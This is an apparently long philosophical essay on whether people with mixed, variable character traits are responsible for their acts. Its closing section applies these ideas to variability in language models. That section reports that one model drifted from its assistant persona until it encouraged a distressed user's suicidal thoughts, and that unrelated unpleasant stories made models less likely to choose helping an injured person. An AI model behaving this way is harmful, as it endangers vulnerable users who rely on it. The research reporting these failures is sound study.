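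A mixed trait contributes more on Talbert's account than on Fischer and Ravizza's, because the beliefs and desires it includes help determine how much weight a person gives to other people's needs. Schlee therefore finds Talbert's account the most favourable of the three. Since a person's character shapes her judgements, on this account she can be responsible both for developing her traits and for having them, at least if they are broad.

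But Schlee thinks Talbert makes too many people responsible. She imagines that someone manipulates Hannah, an honest woman, overnight so that she wakes up with a deceitful person's psychology. Talbert would hold the new Hannah responsible for her lies because her new values guide her actions as anyone's values do. Schlee objects that Hannah had no part in acquiring these values and that the manipulation bypassed her ability to assess them. This seems a strong objection to blaming her on the first morning. It weakens if she spends the next ten years defending her lies and turning down chances to change.

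Talbert therefore comes closest to holding that a certain sort of character is enough for responsibility, wherever it came from. But he makes an exception for people whose manipulation takes away their capacity to reflect and govern themselves. A lasting tendency to lie is not enough to make Hannah responsible if she cannot judge what counts as a reason.

Sher is especially interested in people who do wrong without realising it, such as someone who forgets the birthday of a friend she cares about. He thinks such a person can be responsible if she had evidence that she was acting wrongly, should have recognised it, and failed to because of attitudes, dispositions or traits that make her who she is. So Peter could be responsible even if he never noticed the man, as long as he should have noticed him and failed to because of, for example, his preoccupation with punctuality. Talbert would excuse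 Peter. Fischer and Ravizza probably would too, unless his failure to notice resulted from an earlier choice he made knowingly.

Mixed traits fit Sher's account well. Schlee observes that Sher describes character as a collection of interrelated tendencies, which is close to Miller's picture, and that Sher thinks a bad act can come from features that are not bad in themselves. A wish to be punctual is one such feature. But Sher counts a feature as part of who someone is only if it belongs to the larger set of states and traits that support her capacity to respond to reasons. If she lacks that capacity altogether, none of her features count. So even on Sher's account, which gives traits the largest role in explaining a wrong act, traits make someone responsible only if she has the more general capacity to respond to reasons.

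Schlee reports that Sher denies that people are responsible for merely having bad traits, because having a trait is not something a person brings about or does for a reason. She extends this to good traits. She also thinks his account has trouble with how people develop mixed traits, since few people can foresee how a career or marriage will change their character. On her own proposal, responsibility for traits requires only a rough awareness of one's character and can come in degrees.

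Applied to the three promise-keepers, the accounts agree about Clara and Dev but not about Iris:

| Account | Clara | Dev | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Ravizza | Responsible, because her deliberation responds to reasons | Not responsible, because the die does not | Not responsible, because the mechanism is not her own |
| Talbert | Responsible, because her lapses show how she weighs her friends' claims | Not responsible, because no judgement of his explains what he does | Responsible only if the device gives her values that guide her, and not if it simply moves her |
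| Sher | Responsible, because her lapses come from traits that belong to a rational agent | Not responsible, because he cannot respond to reasons at all | Probably not responsible, for the same reason |

Clara's lapses come from a mixed and variable character, and she is responsible for them under all three accounts. Her 70 per cent record alone would not be enough to support that conclusion under any of the accounts.

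### Capacities instead of traits

Nelkin (2011) argues in *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility* that a person is responsible for an action if and only if she acts with the ability to recognise and act for good reasons. If this is right, a mixed character is not enough for responsibility, because a being could have one without this ability. It is not necessary either, unless the ability requires such a character.

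Brink's account has a similar basis. He thinks responsible agents need what he calls normative competence, which has two parts: a cognitive capacity to tell right from wrong and a volitional capacity to act accordingly. To be responsible for a particular wrong, a person also needs a fair opportunity to avoid it, which she may lack if someone coerces her. He summarises the case for blame or punishment in a formula:

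P ∝ D, where D = W × R

How much blame or punishment fits depends on what the person deserves, which depends on how wrong the act was and how responsible she was for it. Neither factor measures how consistent her character is. If Dev breaks a promise but has no capacity to respond to reasons, he is not responsible for breaking it, so he deserves no blame, however serious the breach and however consistently he has behaved in the past.

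Brink insists that responsibility depends on having these capacities, not on using them well. Otherwise every wrongdoer would have an excuse, since anyone who does wrong has failed to respond properly to a reason. Clara can therefore have the capacity to keep a promise on the evening she breaks it, and someone with an uneven record can still be fully responsible.

Warmke distinguishes an earlier wave of situationism, which cast doubt on character traits, from a later one, which casts doubt on free and responsible agency. The later challenge can succeed even if people have all the traits Miller attributes to them. In *Freedom, responsibility and the challenge of situationism* (2005), Nelkin argued that the experiments matter for responsibility mainly because they make us wonder whether people regularly act with the capacities that responsible agents need. Miller also moved from traits to this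 question in a 2017 chapter, *Situationism and Free Will*.

Nelkin, as Warmke quotes her, worries that people in the experiments seem "stuck" acting for bad reasons, or at least not for good ones. Warmke separates several ways this could happen. Hurry might keep Peter from noticing the man at all. Warmke compares this to a metal screen that hides the man from view, which would excuse Peter without damaging his ability to respond to reasons. Hurry would be a greater threat to that ability if Peter saw that the man was in pain but could not recognise this as a reason to stop, or if he recognised the reason but could not act on it. Some of Milgram's volunteers may have been in this last position, knowing that they should stop while the pressure to obey kept them going.

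Brink and others reply that situations may affect how people use their capacities without taking the capacities away. A man who snaps at a friend might have held his tongue if he had noticed that the friend was injured. If so, he was able to respond to reasons even though he didn't. On this view, the smell of a bakery can make someone more likely to help, but she is still able to help elsewhere.

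The experiments fit this reply but do not establish it. Fourteen of Milgram's 40 volunteers stopped before the highest shock, so the experimenter's instructions did not make stopping impossible for everyone, but this does not show that the other 26 could have stopped. Sixty-three per cent of the unhurried seminarians helped, but they were different people from the hurried ones, so their helping does not show that the hurried ones could have helped. Being late also gave the hurried students a reason of sorts not to stop, since, as Brink points out, they had promised to give a talk. A student who weighed that promise against the man's need and chose badly would have responded to reasons, unlike a shopper whose helpfulness changed with a smell.

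In *Does Situationism Threaten Free Will and Moral Responsibility?*, McKenna and Warmke (2017) defend what they call pessimistic realism. They accept that the experiments are unflattering but deny that situations generally destroy people's ability to respond to reasons. Schlee quotes their warning that most people may be "much closer to the minimum threshold than we'd like". In *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, Vargas (2013) takes the threat more seriously. He thinks accounts based on responsiveness to reasons can largely survive it, but only if their supporters give up several familiar assumptions about responsible agency.

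We may have to give up the assumption that a person has the relevant capacity either in every situation or in none. Brink himself allows that the heat of battle can impair normative competence enough to give a soldier a full or partial excuse, though he doubts that this extends to most wrongdoing in wartime. If capacities can fail in this way, they may vary across situations as much as the behaviour they help to produce. But an occasional failure would not mean that someone had stopped being a moral agent. Schlee notes that Fischer and Ravizza distinguish an exemption, which applies to someone who lacks the general capacity for responsibility, from an excuse, which covers a particular event such as an accident.

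Clara's lapses could be culpable or excusable, and we can't tell which from her yearly total. If she would have gone out on a tired evening to take a friend to the hospital, her tiredness is a poor excuse for leaving another friend at the station. But there may be nights when she is so exhausted that she would stay at home whatever was at stake. She has an excuse for those nights, but she is still a moral agent who can deserve blame for the others.

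## Blame for a single act and blame for a trait

Clara, who kept 70 per cent of her promises, is a moral agent, and so is nearly every adult with a mixed and variable character. It is less clear how her uneven record affects the blame she deserves when she leaves a friend waiting at a station. Some philosophers think blame for an act depends on something lasting in the person who did it. If they are right, someone whose conduct varies widely may deserve less blame for her worst moments than someone consistently bad.

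### Hume on what lasts in a person

David Hume gave the best-known version of this view. In a passage quoted in *Hume on Exculpation* (2009), he says that actions are by nature "temporary and perishing". An act may break every rule of morality, but if it came from nothing "durable or constant" in the person, "the person is not responsible for it". Because the act is over by the time anyone blames the person, Hume thinks blame requires something in the person that outlasts the act.

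Hume's view excuses too much if it allows blame only for acts that come from a character trait. It would excuse an accountant who hid a loss after thirty honest years. It would also excuse a mild man who loses his temper in a car park and breaks a stranger's nose, but not a habitual brawler who threw the same punch.

Many scholars take Hume's "durable principles" to be character traits, but Chamberlain (2026) argues in *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and “Durable Principles of the Mind”* that they have misread him. On Chamberlain's reading, a durable principle is an unbroken chain of connected thoughts and feelings that starts before an act and continues after it, perhaps for only a few minutes. In the car park, the chain would include the man's anger, his desire to hurt the stranger and his shame afterwards. Chamberlain admits that this is a peculiar use of "durable", but thinks Hume meant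 only that the chain lasts longer than the act.

Chamberlain's best evidence is Hume's discussion of a wilful murder. Hume sets out to list everything about the case that could make it vicious, and names only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts. Hume's passage about responsibility is harder to fit to Chamberlain's reading, because it mentions the person's "characters and disposition". But Chamberlain argues that Hume sometimes uses "disposition" for someone's state of mind at a single time.

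Whatever Hume meant, the claim is much more plausible on Chamberlain's reading. It still excuses the man whose arm spasms, since no thoughts or feelings of his led to the blow. But nearly every intentional act comes from a chain of thoughts or feelings, so a variable character would excuse almost nobody.

### Whether a cruel act needs a cruel person

Luvisotto and Roessler defend a related view in *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*. Under their Dependence thesis, whether an action is generous depends on whether the agent is generous. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who held that a virtuous act must come from a firm and unchangeable character. If the same is true of cruelty, a person without a cruel character cannot act cruelly, however much pain she causes.

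The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that whether an act is virtuous or vicious depends on the person's motive at the time, not on his longer-lasting traits. If you saw a man kick a dog, evidently for the pleasure of hurting it, you would call the kick vicious without waiting to learn whether he was likely to do it again. Similarly, a military committee would give a medal to a soldier who threw himself on a grenade to save his comrades, even if nobody knew whether he was usually brave.

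Luvisotto and Roessler think these cases refute only a "monolithic" conception of character, on which a generous person is reliably generous everywhere. They prefer the picture they find in Montaigne, who saw himself as both truthful and lying, and both generous and miserly, depending on how he turned. On this looser conception, someone who acts generously has at least some generosity, even if it is fragile or recent. They set no minimum number of generous acts for having the trait. If a supposedly generous person keeps acting ungenerously, they ask for an explanation.

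They also change Hurka's examples to show that character still matters. Suppose the committee awarded the medal but stated on record that it did not mean to imply that the soldier was brave. That would be about as strange as withholding the medal. Similarly, an onlooker who knew the dog-kicker well and was sure there was no viciousness in him would be puzzled by the kick, and might ask whether the dog had threatened him or whether he was in a normal state of mind.

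Their explanation is that we often need to know something about a person's character to understand her motives. Someone offered a job with a higher salary but more teaching may have good reasons both to accept and to refuse. If she accepts, the salary alone does not explain her choice, since she could equally have refused because of the teaching. But if we know she has a slightly greedy streak, we can understand why the salary mattered more to her.

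The onlooker reasonably asks whether the man really meant to hurt the dog for pleasure, but that is a question about the kick. If he did, the kick was cruel, however gentle he had been before. His character was useful as evidence of his motive. Luvisotto and Roessler can accept this, because they would say that a man with such a motive has at least a streak of cruelty. But then they cannot use their thesis to clear anyone of a cruel act on the grounds that he is usually kind. They still disagree with Hurka about whether calling the kick cruel implies something about the man, but that makes little difference to whether he deserves blame for it.

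### Acting out of character

People sometimes defend a friend by saying that she acted out of character. That defence has no clear place in Miller's theory if, as Doris and Spino suspect, he can always find a disposition to fit whatever a person did.

Their example is Sara, who has always been helpful in good moods and unhelpful in bad ones. At a new job, she becomes consistently helpful, even in bad moods, because she wants to make friends with her colleagues. She is no more helpful anywhere else. Her old friends might say that helping in a bad mood is not like her, but a mixed-trait theorist could count her colleagues' influence as a new feature of her helping trait.

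Miller can still distinguish three explanations of Sara's helpfulness. If she was always disposed to help people whose friendship she wanted, she is acting in character, and her old friends had never seen her among people she was trying to win over. If she acquired the disposition at the new job, her character has changed. Her helpfulness would be out of character if it came from no lasting disposition, for instance because a new medicine had made her unusually compliant for a week. Her behaviour in the first weeks of an earlier job might help us decide between these explanations. So the theory allows for acts that are out of character, but it would often be hard to show that a particular act is one of them.

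Whole trait theory deals with rare acts more simply, by including them in the distribution. Suppose a man speaks savagely to his family on about one evening in 100. If the evenings are independent, the chance of at least one savage evening in the next 100 is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

His family should therefore expect it to happen again soon. On this approach, the rarer such acts are in his past record, the more out of character the act is. One improvement is that a researcher can work out how unusual an act would be before it happens.

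But we cannot tell where an act came from by how rare it is. The man may be savage whenever his father telephones, and rarely savage only because his father seldom calls. Another man with the same record may have had occasional bad reactions to a drug. To tell them apart, a whole trait theorist has to look at the mechanisms that produce the distribution. Whether the man knew what he was saying and could have stopped matters more for blame than whether he often says such things.

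### Two liars

The difference between what an act tells us about someone and what she deserves for it is easier to see with numbers.

In a hypothetical used-bicycle shop, Maya and Felix each serve half the customers. Maya lies in 5 per cent of the situations that tempt her to, and Felix in 40 per cent. A customer who does not know which of them she is dealing with asks whether anyone has checked the brakes. The seller says yes, knowing that nobody has.

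When the customer discovers the lie, she can calculate the probability that she was dealing with Felix:

(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.200 / 0.225 ≈ 0.89

One lie has raised the probability that the customer has met a frequent liar from 50 to 89 per cent. A truthful answer in the same tempting situation would have lowered it only to 39 per cent, so here a lie is stronger evidence than a truthful answer. The result also depends on how common sellers like Felix are. If only one seller in 20 were like him and the rest were like Maya, the probability after the same lie would be just 30 per cent.

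None of these figures measures how wrong the lie was. Whether Maya or Felix told it, the liar knew the brakes might be unsafe and risked the customer's safety to make a sale. Unless the two differ in some other way, each would deserve the same blame for telling it.

Felix probably deserves more blame than Maya over a year because he tells more lies. If each faces 200 tempting situations, he will tell about 80 lies and she will tell about 10. But telling more lies does not make each of his lies worse than each of hers.

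A person's record can still affect blame indirectly. If Maya hardly ever lies, her manager might ask whether someone had threatened her, and a threat could partly excuse her. If the manager had already caught Felix lying and explained the danger to customers, Felix might deserve more blame for ignoring the warning. Judges often give longer sentences to people with previous convictions, partly because, as Schlee explains, a record suggests that the offender may commit the crime again. That risk may be a good reason to protect the public from him, but it does not show that his latest theft was worse than a first offender's.

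### When a bad mood excuses

Inhibitors such as bad moods bear more directly on the question of excuses. *Situationism and criminal responsibility*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, applies the situationist worry about responsibility to criminal law, citing noise, time pressure and passing moods. But a factor can make wrongdoing more likely without excusing it. For example, the prospect of a large profit makes fraud more likely, but nobody thinks it excuses the fraud.

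Like Clara's exhaustion, a bad mood fully excuses someone only if it leaves them unable to recognise or act on a reason to behave better. Hume observed that an obliging person may give a peevish answer when he has a toothache or has not eaten. If such a man snaps at his daughter but would have answered his employer politely a minute later, he could probably have controlled himself. The toothache made that harder, so he may deserve less blame, but he still deserves some.

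Schlee draws a similar distinction between ordinary temperament and extreme phobias. A shy person may find it hard to speak up for someone else but can still respond to reasons for doing so. Someone with an extreme phobia may be unable to respond to such reasons, which can excuse her or greatly reduce her responsibility.

Many experiments on mood and helping concern favours that nobody is obliged to do. A woman who declines to volunteer for a charity because she feels miserable has usually done nothing wrong, so she doesn't need an excuse. But a seller who lies about brakes because he feels miserable does need one, since his customers are entitled to the truth whatever his mood.

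People can also prepare for their moods. A man who knows he becomes vicious when he is hungry can eat before a difficult conversation. If he never does, hunger becomes a weaker excuse each time, because he could have prevented the problem. How much blame he deserves then depends partly on how well he knows his own character.

### Answering for the trait itself

According to Schlee, a person is directly responsible for a trait if she is responsible for having it, and indirectly responsible if she is responsible for the actions through which she developed it. Felix, for example, might be responsible both for being so ready to lie and for the years of small lies that made lying easy for him.

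A familiar objection is that nobody creates their own character from scratch. People's early choices come from a temperament and upbringing they did not choose, and those choices shape the character behind their later ones. Schlee agrees, but denies that responsibility for a trait requires control over it. She thinks people are responsible for a trait only if it reflects what they care about and count as a reason, and only if they acquired it voluntarily. The second condition excludes people whose values someone else implanted overnight. A deprived childhood usually reduces responsibility without removing it, if the person can still recognise and respond to reasons.

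The person must also know roughly what she is like, though she need not know the dozens of small dispositions that may make up her honesty. Schlee's example is Nancy, who tends to be honest when she is in a good mood and to lie when she feels like it, but need not know that she follows this pattern. She can be directly responsible if she knows that she is often untruthful and is content to stay that way. She can be indirectly responsible only if she knows that repeated lying tends to make people more dishonest. Schlee compares this with drinking, because people know that regular drinking can become a habit even though no single drink makes someone an alcoholic.

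Schlee is right that people can know their general tendencies without knowing every detail. But the details often make a trait mixed. A woman may know that she helps people a lot without realising that she does so mainly to relieve guilt. She could answer for being helpful, but it is harder to see how she could answer for a dependence on guilt that she has never noticed. If a friend points it out and she shrugs it off, it is easier to argue that she is responsible for it.

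Sher denies that people are responsible for merely having a trait. Schlee replies that people can influence how their traits develop from now on, which seems to support indirect responsibility better than direct responsibility. If Felix knows he lies often and does nothing about it, others can blame him for failing to change, as well as for each lie. His rate of 40 per cent matters to the blame for failing to change, although it did not make the lie about the brakes any worse.

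### Whether other people can judge a character

Blaming someone for a trait is fair only if we have good grounds for thinking she has it. Miller's theory seems to make such grounds hard to find, because it implies that people are usually mistaken when they call someone honest or cruel. Evan Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* defends these everyday judgements.

Westra compares Miller's view to an outbreak of a new virus in a town where the doctors know only two others, both rare. The new virus sometimes causes a symptom of one and sometimes a symptom of the other, so different doctors give the same patient contradictory diagnoses. If most people had mixed traits and observers had only the concepts of virtue and vice, he would expect similar disagreement about who is honest or kind.

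The agreement between self-ratings and other people's ratings counts against this. For the personality dimension Honesty-Humility, the two correlate at about .43 to .54. One study found lower agreement on individual moral traits, at .15 to .42, but when it compared judgements of which traits were stronger or weaker in the same person, the two correlated at .73. Agreement also tends to increase as people get to know each other better, which would be surprising if they were relying only on shared stereotypes. Other people's ratings of someone's Honesty-Humility also predict how fairly that person divides money in an experiment.

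This is good evidence that observers notice real differences between people, but it does not show that they apply the words "honest" and "cruel" correctly. Observers could agree that Maya is more honest than Felix even if neither is honest enough to have the virtue. Miller could therefore accept all the correlations and still say that most people fall short of virtue.

Westra disputes that claim because most of the helping experiments involve strangers. We spend about 60 per cent of our social time with just 15 people, and Westra thinks ordinary standards of character mainly concern how someone behaves within such circles. Diary studies of lying give him some support. People told most of their less serious lies to casual acquaintances, and regarded lies to friends and relatives as more serious. Westra predicts that people will also be much more compassionate towards those they know than towards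 strangers, but says testing this will require measuring compassion in everyday life.

If this view is right, Felix's friends may be justified in calling him honest because he tells them the truth. The bicycle customer has no such evidence, and his honesty with his friends did not make her brakes safe. She can blame Felix for lying to her, but she would need to know much more about him before condemning his whole character.

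## How variable language models are, measured as distributions

A researcher can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, each time in a fresh conversation, and count the different answers. Chatbots are easier to study in this respect than Felix, because nobody can put him in exactly the same situation twice to see whether he lies again. Some researchers who study chatbots this way have borrowed their methods from personality psychology.

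### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. The model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The software picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose a user asks whether to tell a shop that it gave her too much change, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" a probability of 0.2. About one answer in five will begin with "No". Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of that answer will probably defend keeping the money. (Whether such a draw resembles a choice is a separate question.)

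A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.8 to about 0.67, and at 0.5 it rises to about 0.94. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

Answers can also vary with the context, which is all the text the model receives, including instructions and the conversation so far. They vary between models too, because developers train them differently. If one chatbot tells the user to return the money and another tells her to keep it, the models may differ, they may have had different instructions, or the software may have drawn a different first word by chance.

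### One formula for people and models

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, write behaviour as the sum of three terms:

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

Here τ is a stable level, s(X) is the response to the situation X, and ε is noise. The formula is used to describe the people whom language models simulate, but it can also describe the models themselves.

For Ruth, who rated her extraversion for two weeks, τ is her average, s(X) is her reaction to company, and ε is everything else that affects her ratings. For a model, τ is its average level across contexts, s(X) is the shift a particular context produces, and ε is the effect of random sampling.

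Noise is easier to measure in a model than in Ruth, whose noise includes every influence the researcher failed to record, such as a bad night's sleep. A researcher can run a model repeatedly on exactly the same context, so any differences between the answers come from sampling. The researcher can then change the context and measure how much the average answer changes.

The same situation can affect individuals differently, as it does Ruth and her brother Omar. Harry and Feng add another term for these differences, because a simulation could perfectly reproduce the response that people share and still get every individual wrong.

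Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, had already described a model's character with distributions. They defined a trait as a score for a set of answers, such as the percentage that are truthful. A model has the trait consistently if repeated measurements give similar scores. In one experiment they drew 100 yes-or-no questions designed to reveal hostility towards LGBTQ people, scored the answers, and repeated this 100 times. GPT-4 showed less hostility than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and its scores varied less.

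Each of those scores averages 100 answers, so a narrow distribution does not show that individual answers are predictable. Even a model that answered at random would score about 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points.

### How much is chance

Sampling often adds little variation when the context stays fixed. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared how people and a language model interpret sentences containing "only" and "even". At a temperature of 1, the model gave the highest possible rating in every trial with "only". Its answers to a subset of the items stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2, with 20 samples for each item and condition at each temperature. This would happen if nearly all the probability were on one answer. With only one alternative, an answer that has a probability of 0.999 at a temperature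 of 1 still has a probability of about 0.97 at a temperature of 2.

Longer answers vary more in wording but may still mean much the same thing. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports on 38 models that each gave 50 responses to every prompt. For every model, responses to the same prompt stayed close in meaning.

One earlier result seems to conflict with these. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave personality questionnaires to models and people, and found that the models' scores fluctuated significantly more. The models' answers also changed when the researchers reworded the questions. They therefore propose a "Distributed Personality Framework", which treats a model's traits as distributed and driven by its inputs, unlike the comparatively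 fixed traits of humans.

The findings conflict partly because the researchers made different comparisons. *CogGym* (2026) found that repeated runs of a model at a temperature of 1 reproduced only a fraction of the variation between different people. Wang and colleagues compared a model's repeated scores with those of people who retook the same test. If, for example, different people's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, one person's repeated scores have one of 0.3, and a model's repeated scores have one of 0.5, the model varies more than one person does but less than a group of people does. Testing one model a thousand times is therefore a poor substitute for testing a thousand people, even if the model is less consistent than any of them.

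### One personality prompt in four settings

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) applied whole trait theory to language models. They instructed a model to act as someone high or low in one of the Big Five traits, for example as a "reserved, quiet, and reflective" person. This agent then talked to a second agent that had no personality instructions. In different settings, it had to answer casual questions, argue with a seller over a refund, agree with its partner on which artworks to rescue first from a burning museum, and comfort someone in distress.

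Agents with highly agreeable personalities reached agreement in 90 per cent of the museum conversations but only 20 per cent of the refund disputes. Disagreeable agents reached it in 70 per cent and zero. The setting therefore made a larger difference than the personality prompt, though agreeable agents agreed more often in both. Extraverted agents agreed more often than introverted ones in the museum (80 per cent against 40) but less often in the dispute (10 per cent against 20). That reversal may mean very little, because the round percentages suggest that each condition had ten conversations, and the gap in the dispute would then be a single conversation.

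Han and colleagues interpret the variation as sensitivity to context, like that described in people by whole trait theory, rather than as inconsistency. Agreeable agents reached agreement more often in both settings, which fits this interpretation. But disputes make agreement harder for almost anyone, so much of the variation is not evidence of a particular personality. The agents' language also varied too little in some respects to resemble a person's. A word-counting program scored agreeable agents' positive emotion at 10.3 or 10.4 in all four settings, and disagreeable agents' at 4.6 or 4.7. An agreeable person would presumably use fewer cheerful words in an angry refund dispute than in small talk.

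Whole trait theory also says that mechanisms such as goals produce the variation. Han and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether models have such a mechanism. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's apparent personality changed with its role and style of expression, even when its personality instructions stayed the same, but it denies that this gives the model a personality in the psychological sense.

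### Irrelevant stories and moral judgements

Situationists have long cited experiments in which a pleasant smell or a loud noise changed how people treated others. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar effects in models. It used 30 short stories and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. One story might describe a picnic and another a foul smell. The set left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because these could reasonably excuse someone from ordinary duties.

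In the main experiment, a model read a story and then chose between two actions in a scenario that happened "later". There were 687 clear-cut scenarios, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 dilemmas. Where one action followed a moral rule and the other broke it, Shaw and colleagues calculated:

P = p(follow) / (p(follow) + p(break))

These probabilities come directly from the model rather than from randomly sampled answers, so sampling chance could not have produced the reported differences.

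In clear-cut scenarios, an unpleasant story reduced Llama-3.2-3B's probability of following the rule by more than 30 percentage points on average, compared with no story. Unpleasantness explains only part of this drop, because pleasant and neutral stories also reduced the probability. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones reduced it by just over 10 points in the most affected model. A change of that size is still troubling when the story is about a bad smell and the decision is whether to help an injured person.

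The other models were Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 varied less than the small models. An unpleasant story made it less likely to follow the rule in clear-cut scenarios, but had no statistically significant effect in dilemmas or on its verdicts about other people's behaviour in two further datasets. Larger models may therefore be less affected by such stories, though one large model is weak evidence for a trend. None of the four models is from 2026, so the results could be quite different for current models.

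An unpleasant story in these experiments resembles one of Miller's inhibitors. Miller thinks people in bad moods want to feel better, but a shift in a model's probabilities is not evidence that the model does. A closer test of the parallel would vary the burdens and benefits of helping, as Weyant did with people, to see whether unpleasant stories can also make models more helpful.

### Drift during a conversation

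The context also changes as a conversation continues. In persona drift, a chatbot gradually moves away from the persona, or character, it presented at the start. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. One explanation reviewed in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) is that the opening instructions lose influence as the conversation gets longer.

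In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied drift inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average for the default assistant, which gave them a scale of how assistant-like the model's activations are at any moment.

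The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and other practical tasks, but drifted away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own workings. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a normal range reduced harmful responses of this kind. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona. Even so, the drift was partly predictable from the topic of the conversation.

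Coding conversations turn out to be less stable on a different measure. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, took a real coding session with 1,242 user turns, copied it at 12 points, and asked each copy questions such as which programming language it preferred. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to the cautious manner of an assistant, which usually includes denying that it has preferences. The researchers then compared these scores with scores after meaningless text of the same length:

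drift = score after meaningless text − score after the real session

Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 showed drift of at least 0.30. Drift was usually present at the first point the researchers tested and did not build up steadily. A gradual loss of influence from opening instructions does not easily explain this pattern, though it may still explain drift in personas that users set up themselves. A short reminder in the conversation brought nearly all the models back to the assistant's manner.

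The size of the drift is much less certain. When Ding and colleagues extended the study to 57 sessions, using Claude Sonnet 5, their main judge found an average drift of 0.165. But five judges disagreed even about its direction, and their combined estimate was about 1 per cent of the scale. The judges did agree that some models drift more than others. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20, GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between, so newer models are not uniformly steadier. The questions concern tone and expressed preferences, so a model that drifts on this measure has not necessarily become less honest.

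### Telling models apart

If Claude and GPT models answer a personality questionnaire differently, they may have different traits, or they may use the answer scale differently. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) separated these possibilities by comparing answers to statements that measure the same trait in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent who agrees with both is probably biased towards agreeing.

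Let F be a respondent's average answer to the first kind of question and R the average answer to the second kind, on a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3. The estimates are:

trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

Someone who averages 4 on the first kind of question and 2 on the second has a trait score of 4 and no bias. Someone who averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a bias of 1. A questionnaire with only the first kind of question would give both people a 4 for anxiety.

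Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with 20,993 people. Across the Big Five, bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models but only 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. The ten commercial models, which included three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open models but more biased than the average person. Random sampling cannot explain this result because the researchers set the temperature to zero.

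The result undermines most claims that one model is more extraverted or anxious than another, but it doesn't show that models have no dispositions. A questionnaire that asks whether the respondent likes parties may be a bad test for a language model, which can't attend them. And if every model were equally honest, honesty would explain none of the variation between them, even if they were all very honest.

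Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, found differences between models that this kind of bias cannot explain. They asked ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on scales such as how moral or exciting each word is. Every model rated each word five times, which produced about 74.9 million ratings. They divided each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

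The word term covers what the models agree on. The model term covers bias, a general tendency to rate high or low, such as when a model rates every word as slightly more moral than other models do. The model-by-word term covers differences on particular words, such as when a model rates "gambling" unusually severely and "gossip" unusually leniently.

On average this term accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance, ranging from 4.8 per cent for how pleasant words are to 34.0 per cent for how strongly they suggest a gender. A model's peculiarities on one scale were also easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other scales than from those of other models. So models seem to differ in stable ways in how they respond to particular words. This is closer to Doris's picture of many narrow dispositions than to a few broad traits. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences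 affect what the models do, and their sample included no leading commercial models.

### Varying and imitating variation

A model's own variability is different from its ability to imitate or respond to variability in people. A model that imitates this variability poorly may still vary a lot in its own behavior.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, found that language models are "state-blind", meaning that their responses barely change with the user's psychological state. They first estimated psychological profiles from 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, each of whom had posted in three different communities. Between 72 and 74 per cent of the variation in these profiles was between posts by the same user, although this figure includes measurement error. They then asked three language models value-laden questions, each time describing the user with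 one of six profiles. The models gave nearly the same response whether the profile described someone panicking or someone confident.

This finding concerns how models respond to changes in people, so it is not evidence that a model's own behaviour is stable. A model could give anxious and confident users the same advice and still give different moral verdicts after a story about a foul smell. A model that simulated moody people perfectly might also answer with complete consistency when it was not playing anyone. Harry and Feng found that simulated people with fixed personas behave almost the same in every situation, far more consistently than real people do. This is a failure to imitate people, and it does not show how much the underlying model varies between personas.

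### What counts as one individual

To compare within-person variation in people with variation in chatbots, a researcher has to decide what in a chatbot corresponds to one person. A human being normally has one body, one character and one set of memories, whereas the same trained model can present many personas, and the same persona can appear in thousands of separate conversations at once. Meyer and colleagues count each model in its default state as one respondent, but acknowledge that what makes a model an individual is an open question.

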